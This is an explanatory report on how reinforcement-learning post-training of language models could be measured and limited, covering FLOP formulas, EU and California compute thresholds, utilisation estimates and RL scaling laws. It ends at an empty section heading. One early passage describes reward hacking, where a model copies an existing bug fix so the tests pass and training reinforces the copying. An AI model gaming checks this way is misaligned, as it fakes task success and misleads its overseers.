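# Choosing the quantity to limit in reinforcement learning: FLOPs, environments, verifiers or effective compute

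## How an RL run works and what a limit on it is for

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model through scored attempts. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use RL late in training. They start with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. All training after that, including RL, is called post-training.

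A government or industry body that wanted to limit the RL stage would have to choose what to measure. It could count computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, and it could adjust that count for better methods. It could also count the training tasks, regulate what scores them, restrict their subject, or test the resulting model instead of limiting its training. Which of these would be effective depends a good deal on how an RL run works.

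### One run, step by step

A run starts from a base model, which here means the model as it stands when the run begins, possibly after earlier rounds of post-training. The developer also needs tasks, such as repairing a code repository. Barber and Denain give this example in their account of the trade in training environments, for which they interviewed 18 people at startups and AI developers. The task uses a snapshot of a repository from a time when some of its tests failed, and a prompt tells the model to repair the bug. The model works in an environment, which consists of an operating system, the files, and the tools for reading and changing them. At the end, a verifier, which many developers call a grader, runs the tests. In the common form of this task, it checks that the failing tests now pass and that the previously passing tests still do.

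The model then works on the repair by reading a file, running the tests, editing a function and running the tests again. Each result is added to the text the model uses to choose its next action. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Rollouts vary widely in length. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI. The median rollout took 7 minutes and one turn on mathematics and science, and 93 minutes and 249 turns on software engineering.

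One rollout per task is not enough, because the usual methods learn by comparing attempts at the same task. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, drew 48 mathematics problems per update and had the model attempt each one 16 times, which makes 768 rollouts. The verifier gives each rollout a score r, and the software turns the score into an "advantage", a measure of how much better the rollout did than its siblings:

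A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 repairs pass the tests, so four rollouts score 1 and twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The software then shifts the weights in proportion to these advantages, making the tokens of the successes more probable and those of the failures less probable. It clips the change so that no single update moves the model far.

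The new weights go back to the machines that generate rollouts, and the cycle starts again. Khatri and colleagues repeated it 7,400 times in their longest run on a small model, which took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the chip that does the training). A run commonly goes through the same set of tasks 50 to 100 times, according to *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of RL training at the Chinese company ByteDance. A developer can therefore use far more computation without adding any tasks.

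The update depends only on the score. If the model finds a later version of the repository with the bug already fixed and copies the fix, the tests pass and the software reinforces the copying. This is reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to it was the most important quality of an environment.

### Why a task must be neither hopeless nor trivial

When all 16 repairs fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all 16 succeed. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such a group degenerate: it has used up its full share of computation and contributes nothing to the update. (Some methods compare a rollout with the forecast of a separate model, a critic, rather than with its group, and there the cancellation is not exact.)

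In practice developers look for tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The groups are this large because smaller ones often contain no success. At a pass rate of 2%, for example, a group of 16 rollouts contains no success about 72% of the time, compared with about 27% for 64 rollouts and 8% for 128.

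The band of task difficulty that a model can learn from moves as the model improves. A task the model never solves today may become learnable after more training on easier ones, and one it learned a lot from last month may no longer improve it. So a developer can have the same number of tasks and use the same number of FLOPs on them, while the amount the model learns changes a lot.

### Where the computation goes

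Gholipour and colleagues divide one cycle into four timed phases: generating the rollouts, scoring them, computing the weight update, and copying the new weights back. Generating rollouts usually takes the most time, though its share depends on answer length. The share was roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% in earlier measurements they collected, and lower in their own tests, which used shorter answers. The clearest contrast comes from *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a small project that trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model in two RL stages, with much longer answers in the second stage.

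| Run | Rollouts, share of time |
|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues, production-style answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58% |
| He and colleagues, code, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues, mathematics, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues, answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, first stage, 8 billion parameters | 37% (updates 22%) |
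| *CantoneseLLM v2*, first stage, 30 billion parameters | 23% (updates 41%) |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, second stage, 8 billion parameters | 81% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, second stage, 30 billion parameters | 87% |

The main cause is that a model writes its answer one token at a time and can't start a token until it has finished the one before. During the update, the answer is already complete, so the software can process all its tokens together. *History Rhymes* adds two further causes. Generation is limited by the speed of memory rather than arithmetic, so the chips run well below capacity. In a simple set-up, the whole batch also has to wait for its slowest member. In one step that He and colleagues monitored, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

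Scoring often takes very little time. In the first stage of CantoneseLLM v2, it took about eleven seconds over 150 steps. A verifier that is a language model takes longer, but it reads a finished answer in one pass, which is why *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats generation, not assessment, as the time bottleneck. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) profiles a much larger model on 256 GPUs and also finds that rollouts take the most time, followed by updates and then scoring. Long test suites and heavy use of model-based verifiers can change this order, and Lambert lists such verifiers among the reasons why RL at the leading companies costs more than small runs suggest.

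These are all shares of time, and shares of FLOPs can be quite different. When the research institute Epoch AI estimates training costs, it assumes that chips achieve 5 to 20% of their peak speed in RL, against 15 to 35% in pretraining, because so much of RL is generation. By the usual rule of thumb, an update also needs about three times as many FLOPs as generating the same tokens, since it runs through the model forwards and then backwards. If every rollout entered exactly one update, the updates would use more FLOPs than the rollouts even in a run that spent nine-tenths of its time on rollouts. Discarded rollouts and repeated reading of long contexts raise the rollouts' share of FLOPs. Rollouts therefore account for most of the time and the GPU bill, but whether they account for most of the FLOPs varies from run to run.

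### How large the RL stage has become

In early 2025, RL used little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL directly on a pretrained model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. They also report that RL compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4 at Elon Musk's company xAI. Two tenfold increases from 3.75% would bring RL to almost four times the compute of pretraining, if pretraining stayed the same size.

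Some developers now say that their post-training uses more compute than pretraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that this was true of Composer 1.5, for which it scaled RL twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model. It gave no absolute figure. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5 went into "additional training and RL", which does not separate RL from the other training it added to an open model.

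Only outside estimates exist for the largest developers. Lambert reproduces a chart from a news site showing an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute. From the first quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training with RL rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and the chart covers the two companies' budgets, not the training of any one model. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the direction agrees with other evidence. SemiAnalysis also claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL compute alone. OpenAI has since published its own measurements of pretraining quality, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little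 difference in them between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He adds that pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3, so RL is no longer the only source of progress there. A limit on pretraining alone would still have missed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

### Caps, triggers and conditions

A limit on RL is meant to keep dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, from growing faster than developers and governments can test for and contain them. Rules with that aim can take quite different forms.

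A cap is a limit that the developer may not exceed, so the run ends at a set number of FLOPs or tasks, whatever the model can do. A trigger is a level at which something becomes due, such as a test, an outside review or a pause, and training may continue afterwards. Laws that attach duties to a model once its training passes a stated number of FLOPs use triggers. A condition sets no amount and allows training to continue as long as the developer keeps specified safeguards in place. OpenAI acted on something like a condition of its own in August 2026, when it stopped RL for two weeks on models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

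The form of a limit determines how closely the measured quantity must track danger. A cap needs a quantity that tracks danger closely, because a cap in the wrong place either stops harmless work or allows what it was meant to stop. A trigger can use a rougher quantity, because a trigger in the wrong place leads to an unnecessary test or delays a necessary one until the next trigger. A condition needs no level, but somebody still has to decide which runs it covers, and that raises most of the same problems of definition.

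### Five tests for a quantity

Five questions apply to every candidate quantity. A candidate doesn't need a perfect answer to all of them, and a weakness that rules out using it as a cap may be tolerable in a trigger.

1. Does the quantity track dangerous capability? More of it should mean more of the ability in question, at different companies and over several years. OpenAI's measurements show how a respectable number can fail here. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, as a basis for shared safety standards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that the field would agree on common limits. Mowshowitz supports publishing the measure but objects that it covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture".

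2. Can the developer know it before the run? A cap or a requirement of prior approval needs a figure in advance. In RL even the cost of one step is hard to forecast: in a run that He and colleagues followed, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 within 320 steps. Measured capability is harder still to know beforehand, since it exists only once the training has produced it.

3. Can everyone count it the same way? The second RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 if one includes the failed attempts. Both numbers are honest. Two companies that chose differently would report figures almost half as large again for identical work.

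4. Can an outsider check it? Much of what the public knows about the size of RL runs rests on a company's own statement, like Cursor's twentyfold increase with no starting figure, or on analysts' estimates. A limit that binds competitors needs evidence that does not depend on the good faith of the company under inspection, whether it comes from chips, from records or from the model itself.

5. What will developers substitute for it? A limit on one input makes the others more valuable. The software that He and colleagues describe speeds up RL training by as much as 2.6 times without changing the training method, so a ceiling in GPU-hours would have let its users do up to 2.6 times as much of the same training. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 published methods for making rollouts cheaper or getting more learning out of them, and a binding limit would give developers a reason to adopt every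 one that works.

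## RL FLOPs: what is counted

RL FLOPs are the floating-point operations a developer uses for an RL run. The definition is exact only once someone decides where the run begins and ends and which machines it includes. Generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the model clearly count. It is less clear whether to include related work, such as experiments to find good settings, generating training data with another model, and training the base model.

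### Two formulas

Detailed official rules for counting appear in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. A developer may start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, and H their peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average fraction of peak speed that the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

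The alternative is to count operations from the design of the model. In a forward pass the model processes a stretch of text, and in a backward pass the software works out how each weight should change. For a large language model of the standard kind, the total comes to about

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 has a simple origin. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again.

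That formula suits pretraining, but RL needs another term, because a model that is generating rollouts runs forwards only. Suppose it writes G tokens and a fraction k of them goes into one update each. The run then costs about

C ≈ 2PG + 6PGk

The total is 8PG if every rollout enters an update and 5PG if the developer discards half of them. A developer who applied the Commission's shorter formula only to the tokens in the updates would report 75% of the first total and 60% of the second.

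Long rollouts can make the count depend on the method used. The median software-engineering rollout in Lambert's chart had 249 turns. If each turn adds the same amount of text and the software rereads the whole history every time, the model processes about 125 times as much text as the rollout contains. Software normally avoids this by keeping intermediate results, called activations, in memory. The Commission lets developers leave out "recomputation of activations to save memory", so a developer could argue that rereading falls outside the count. The hardware formula includes it because the chips did the work. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, but on a run with long rollouts, the hardware formula and a count that excludes rereading could differ by more than that.

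### DeepSeek-R1-Zero in FLOPs

Developers often give the size of an RL run in GPU-hours, which the hardware formula can convert to FLOPs. The RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The calculation here assumes that the H800 matches the H100's peak speed, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion FLOP per second in one of its worked examples.

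100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 3.56 × 10^23 FLOP

This is the total at full speed, which no real run sustains. The table shows the total at different levels of utilisation. It draws on Epoch AI's assumption for RL; *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open language model; and *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), whose model the next part describes.

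| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | RL FLOPs for R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Epoch AI, low end for RL | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| 10% | *EngGPT2*, upper bound for post-training | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| 20% | Epoch AI, high end for RL | 7.1 × 10^22 |
| 35% | Chen and colleagues, first RL stage | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 50% | European Commission, worked example | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 56% | Chen and colleagues, second RL stage | 2.0 × 10^23 |

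Epoch AI's range seems the best guide to R1-Zero, because Epoch made it for RL and the low figure in *EngGPT2* roughly agrees with it. If that range applies, the RL took between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's 50% is less suitable because it comes from an example about the whole training of a small language model.

Khatri and colleagues estimate that the RL used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. This looks like a ratio of GPU-hours, and it implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining. The share is probably smaller in FLOPs, because pretraining uses chips more fully. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilization ranges, 12.5% for RL and 25% for pretraining, the share is about 1.9%.

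Numerical precision can also change the count. The figure of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, and chips of this family perform about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic could have about twice the FLOPs in the same hours.

### The Thomson accounts

In August 2026 Thomson Reuters published an unusually full account of one model's training. Chen and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-397B, an openly available model, and continued its pretraining on more text. They then ran two short stages of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, followed by two RL stages. The first RL stage used short, varied tasks, and the second used long ones, including complete pieces of legal research.

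Chen and colleagues applied the Commission's hardware formula to each stage, using a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for Nvidia's B200 chip. During both RL stages, 32 chips ran only judges, the language models that score answers. They entered these chips as separate blocks.

| Block | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
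| Preference training, two stages | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| First RL stage, training | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.76 × 10^22 |
| First RL stage, judges | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.8 × 10^21 |
| Second RL stage, training | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
| Second RL stage, judges | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.00 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10^23 |

The four RL blocks add up to 2.03 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 44% of the FLOPs but 57% of the 87,842 GPU-hours. The judges account for 13% of the RL FLOPs. Their share rises to about 21% in the smaller model's RL, which took about 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP, because the same 32 judge chips served a run with fewer training chips, and scoring a long legal report takes as much work whether a large or a small model wrote it.

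These figures are given to three digits but are less precise than that. Chen and colleagues measured utilisation on the small model and applied the values to the large one, and they used the training chips' value for the judge chips as well. They report utilisation of 35.0 ± 16.5% for the first RL stage and 56.3 ± 19.3% for the second. If both values were off by that much in the same direction, the RL total would change by 37%, but the total for all training would change by only 16%, because the estimate for continued pretraining is much more precise. A developer could therefore meet the Commission's 30% margin for a whole model and miss it for the RL alone.

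The utilization values are also high, at 85% for pretraining compared with the 15 to 35% that Epoch AI assumes. The two figures may measure different things. Monitoring software commonly reports the share of time a chip was doing any work, which can be close to 100% while the chip performs a small part of its possible arithmetic. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, so by the operation-counting formula, 2.50 × 10^23 FLOP of continued pretraining would correspond to roughly 2.5 trillion tokens. Anyone with the data records could check whether the model read that many. Chen and colleagues mention this formula as a cross-check but give no result from it. If their RL chips had averaged 10% utilization, the RL total would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the published figure.

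### Items in dispute

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its examples do not mention RL, so the treatment of several parts of an RL run has to be inferred by analogy.

Discarded rollouts probably belong in the total. The closest example in the guidelines is about synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. The same reasoning applies to rollouts that a developer filters out. It fits less well when every attempt at a task fails and the whole group adds nothing to the update, although the developer couldn't have known that in advance.

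It is harder to decide whether to count rollouts that customers paid for. Suppose a company scores answers that its chatbot has already given to users and trains on the best ones. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold and a revoked US reporting rule attach no duties to inference (running a model to produce answers). The chips did the same arithmetic as they would have in an RL run, but the company could record it as a service to customers. The synthetic-data rule arguably covers those answers, since they aren't public, but the company would have generated them anyway.

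The Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train "auxiliary" models, such as the reward models that judge answers, but this exemption does not mention running them. Purely diagnostic testing is also exempt, but a judge's scores determine how the weights change, so the general rule seems to require counting the compute used to run it, as Chen and colleagues did. Somewhat oddly, a developer who uses a lot of compute to train a good judge and little to run it would then report less than one who takes an existing judge and runs it for longer on each answer.

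Verifiers that are ordinary programs add almost no FLOPs. Thomson's rewards use both programs and language models. A judge scores factual accuracy by breaking each answer into separate claims and comparing them with the cited documents, which takes several calls to a language model. A program checks whether a cited court case exists by looking it up in a database. Even large test suites add very little. A million hours on a processor core performing 10 billion operations per second comes to 3.6 × 10^19 operations, about 0.2% of the lowest estimate for R1-Zero. Program verifiers can still slow a run down, but waiting for them lowers utilisation and adds no FLOPs.

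Failed runs and tuning experiments mostly fall outside the EU count. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. The failed attempts in *CantoneseLLM v2*, which used 775 of 2,472 GPU-hours, would probably be exempt. A run that crashed and resumed from its saved weights would count, because the finished model includes the updates made before the crash.

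The wording about humans is becoming harder to apply because software now does at least part of the learning from some experiments. Chen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, an automated search, to choose the data mixture for post-training. The same difficulty arises when AI agents run experiments and adjust the next run themselves. These experiments could use a large amount of compute. Chen and colleagues put the final run of their large model at under $450,000 and total development cost at about $40 million, including staff, legal experts and outside suppliers. If a tenth of that total paid for chips used in experiments, the experiments cost about nine times as much as the final run.

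The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data are private but not if they are public, because public synthetic text is hard to tell from other public text. Thomson's tables do not include this compute, although Chen and colleagues rephrased some of their pretraining data. The first RL stage also started many tasks partway through earlier research sessions, which a model had to produce. By the Commission's reasoning, a developer should count the compute used to generate both the rephrased data and the sessions, unless they are public.

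In distillation, a developer trains a student model to copy the outputs of a teacher model. The Commission exempts the compute that went into training the teacher, which is the largest gap in the count. A teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP to write 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, and training a student of the same size on them once would take another 6 × 10^21. If the teacher learned its skills in an RL run of 10^24 FLOP, the 8 × 10^21 FLOP counted for the student would be less than 1% of the compute in that run.

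When a developer starts from existing weights, the European Commission wants the cumulative total to include the compute used to train them. Chen and colleagues compare their figure of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP with the EU's threshold of 10^25 and conclude that their model is well below it. But their figure leaves out the original training of their base model, Qwen3.5-397B, which may be the largest item.

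### How the law treats RL

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which it presumes when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's explanatory text gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to include. RL is not among these examples, but it changes the weights, and the Commission wants developers to count any compute that contributes directly to such changes. The Commission also treats all later development by the same company as work on the same model, so RL compute is added to a total that includes pretraining.

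A developer must estimate its total compute before pretraining starts, monitor it afterwards, and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Reaching the threshold also requires it to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category even so. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

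A model that passed 10^25 FLOP in pretraining is already in the category when RL begins, so no amount of RL by its developer will trigger a second notification. The duty to assess risks continues throughout the model's life, regardless of how much RL the developer adds.

A company that modifies someone else's model faces a different test, which is closer to a threshold for RL. It takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor would be over that line if, as it has said, it used more compute on post-training than went into the underlying pretrained model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit becomes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk category and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. Thomson's 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP lies between the two.

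The one-third test is also ambiguous for models outside the systemic-risk category, because the guidelines define their training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer could argue that generating rollouts contributes only indirectly, which would remove the term 2PG from the RL formula, and could exclude the judges' compute on the same grounds.

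California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and explicitly counts RL toward that total. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. According to another firm's summary, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Like the EU's threshold, California's combines RL with the rest of training. A developer therefore can't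 avoid it by moving compute from pretraining to RL, but a model already above it meets no new threshold however much RL follows. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have their own definitions, which may differ from California's.

All such totals depend on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU, US or UK regimes.

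Some proposals for international treaties would limit post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. Only Scher's includes a number for post-training, which it would ban above 10^23 FLOP, along with any training above 10^24 FLOP. Miotti's proposal would also regulate post-training, but the comparison lists no figure for it.

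Whether real runs comply with Scher's cap depends heavily on chip utilisation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have broken the cap if its chips averaged more than 28% of their peak speed. At Epoch AI's figure of 5 to 20%, the run would have complied, and at the Commission's 50% it would have used nearly twice the limit. The RL for Thomson's large model used about twice the limit on the published figures, but would comply if the chips averaged below 24%. A treaty could avoid disputes over utilisation by assuming 100% for everyone, which would turn the cap into a limit on chip time multiplied by peak speed. Inspectors could check that more easily, but it would count idle chip time against developers and favour those who found ways to keep their chips busy.

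## How well RL FLOPs track gains in capability

A FLOP limit treats two RL runs of the same size as equally important. Scher's proposed ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, for example, would apply regardless of the model, method or tasks. Yet two runs of 100,000 GPU-hours each produced very different models. DeepSeek used one to train R1-Zero, one of the first strong reasoning models whose RL training outsiders could study in detail. Khatri and colleagues used the other to train an 8-billion-parameter model that solved about 65% of held-out mathematics problems. Their chips were newer than DeepSeek's, and if those chips match the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, the small model's run could have used up to 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the maximum for R1-Zero.

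### The S-shaped law

Khatri and colleagues found that the progress of a stable run follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R(C) is the pass rate (the share of attempts at test problems that succeed), and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach if the run continued indefinitely. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. A, B and C_mid are specific to a given method, base model and set of training problems, and a limit in FLOPs would regulate only C.

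The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with the 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 updates they had the model attempt each one 16 times. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the next 50,000 closely. With their standard recipe, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. On that curve, the model makes 93% of its possible gain in the first 10,000 GPU-hours and another 5% in the next 10,000.

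Other settings gave quite different constants. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

| Setting | Ceiling A | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | Share of possible gain after 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 93% |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 44% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 46% |
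| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 80% |

If a rule stopped every run at 10,000 GPU-hours, the small model, starting from a pass rate of 20%, would reach about 58% with the standard recipe and 40% with the longer answers. At 100,000 GPU-hours the order would reverse, with 61% for the standard recipe and 64% for the longer answers. The level of a cap would therefore influence which method developers prefer, and a method that looks weak below the cap could be the stronger one above it. The base model matters even more, as Scout overtook the small model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute.

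These figures are in GPU-hours, which track FLOPs only within one recipe on one kind of chip. Some of the efficiency gains would be smaller if measured in FLOPs. For instance, the set-up Khatri and colleagues preferred, which streams rollouts continuously to the chips doing the updates, did better partly because it cut idle time, which adds GPU-hours but no FLOPs.

### Methods with different ceilings

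Khatri and colleagues also ran recipes modelled on those behind several well-known models, including DeepSeek's. Their own combination of existing techniques reached the highest ceiling, 61%. The DeepSeek-style recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers exceeded the length limit and were cut off. Runs with this problem typically lost capability as they used more FLOPs, and didn't recover without intervention.

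Some changes that raised the ceiling hardly affect the FLOP count. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using 32-bit arithmetic for the model's final layer, which produces the next-token probabilities. This removes small numerical mismatches between the chips that generate rollouts and those that compute updates. Using a different update formula also raised the ceiling substantially.

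Many other common adjustments, such as how the software averages over rollouts or scales the advantages, mainly changed the speed of learning. Khatri and colleagues tested this by removing one component at a time from their finished recipe and training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings stayed within about 2 percentage points of each other, which is their margin of error, but the efficiency differed.

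The division between ceiling and speed isn't clean, though. The paper's summary lists the choice of training problems among the things that affect only speed, yet in an earlier experiment the ceiling rose when the researchers stopped reusing problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The precision fix that added nine points in a weaker recipe made little difference to the small model in the finished one. It seems that any single technique helps less when the rest of the recipe is good. If so, FLOPs become more comparable as developers converge on similar methods, but less comparable whenever one of them finds a new method and keeps it private.

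Even the pass rate on held-out problems is an imperfect measure of capability. With small batches, the model kept improving on problems like those it had trained on while its scores on external mathematics benchmarks stalled.

### Equal FLOPs on models of different sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied the effect of model size more systematically. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 others. Within the range they studied, the error rate L (the share of test problems the model gets wrong) fell steadily with the FLOPs C:

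log L = −k log C + E

E sets the starting level. The slope k depends on the number of parameters N:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Larger models have a steeper slope, so each additional FLOP helps them more, but the slope levels off towards K_max. For Qwen2.5 models already tuned to follow instructions, the fitted K_max is 0.128 and N₀ is 17.3 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3, an open model family from Meta, and found 0.089 and 11.3 billion. These constants give the effect of a tenfold increase in RL FLOPs:

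| Base model | Fall in error rate from ten times the RL FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 16% |

Every row used the same method, yet a regulator who knew only that a developer had used ten times as many RL FLOPs could not tell whether the error rate had fallen by a hundredth or a fifth. Model size alone doesn't determine the gain either, since the largest Qwen model gained more than the Llama model of nearly the same size. At small FLOP budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because each update takes fewer FLOPs on a smaller model, so the same budget allows more updates.

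Tan and colleagues count the FLOPs used for updates but not for generating rollouts, which lowers every model's total by about the same proportion and hardly affects the slopes. A bigger problem is that their formula has no ceiling, so in principle enough compute would drive the error rate to zero. When Khatri and colleagues tried a related formula on their longest run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the real curve levelled off near 65%. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues offer an S-shaped alternative that also fits their data. Their straight line probably describes the steep middle of the curve well but its end poorly.

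One result supports limiting FLOPs rather than the number of tasks. With the total amount of training fixed, it made little difference whether the model saw many problems once or fewer problems up to 25 times each, although 100 repetitions led to overfitting. But the training was on mathematics, and while scores there rose, scores on code and science questions barely moved and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The FLOPs used in a mathematics run therefore give little information about the model's abilities in other areas.

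### Dividing a fixed budget

Two runs with the same model and the same total can still spend their FLOPs on different work. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split the total into three terms:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

Search compute generates rollouts, learning compute updates the model, and reward compute runs any model that scores the rollouts. The experiments varied the learning share, ρ = C_learning / C_total, at roughly constant total FLOPs. They used models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on the same set of mathematics problems that Khatri and colleagues used. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and generated only two rollouts per problem.

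With simple scoring rules, the 3-billion-parameter model earned its highest training reward when about 72% of the FLOPs went on updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored the steps of each solution instead, the best share was 44%. Wilhelm and Kao caution that this doesn't mean learned scoring needs less learning, because the scoring model itself uses part of the budget. The best split also depended on how performance was measured. Accuracy on outside problems was often highest in the runs with the most updates, while a separate judge of reasoning quality gave its highest scores to a middle setting.

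Still, the differences in final ability were small. The best run for each of five kinds of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on outside problems. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the whole range. The study gives good reason to report the parts of a FLOP total separately, but much less reason to think that dividing the total differently makes small models markedly better at school-style mathematics.

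### Evidence from game-playing agents

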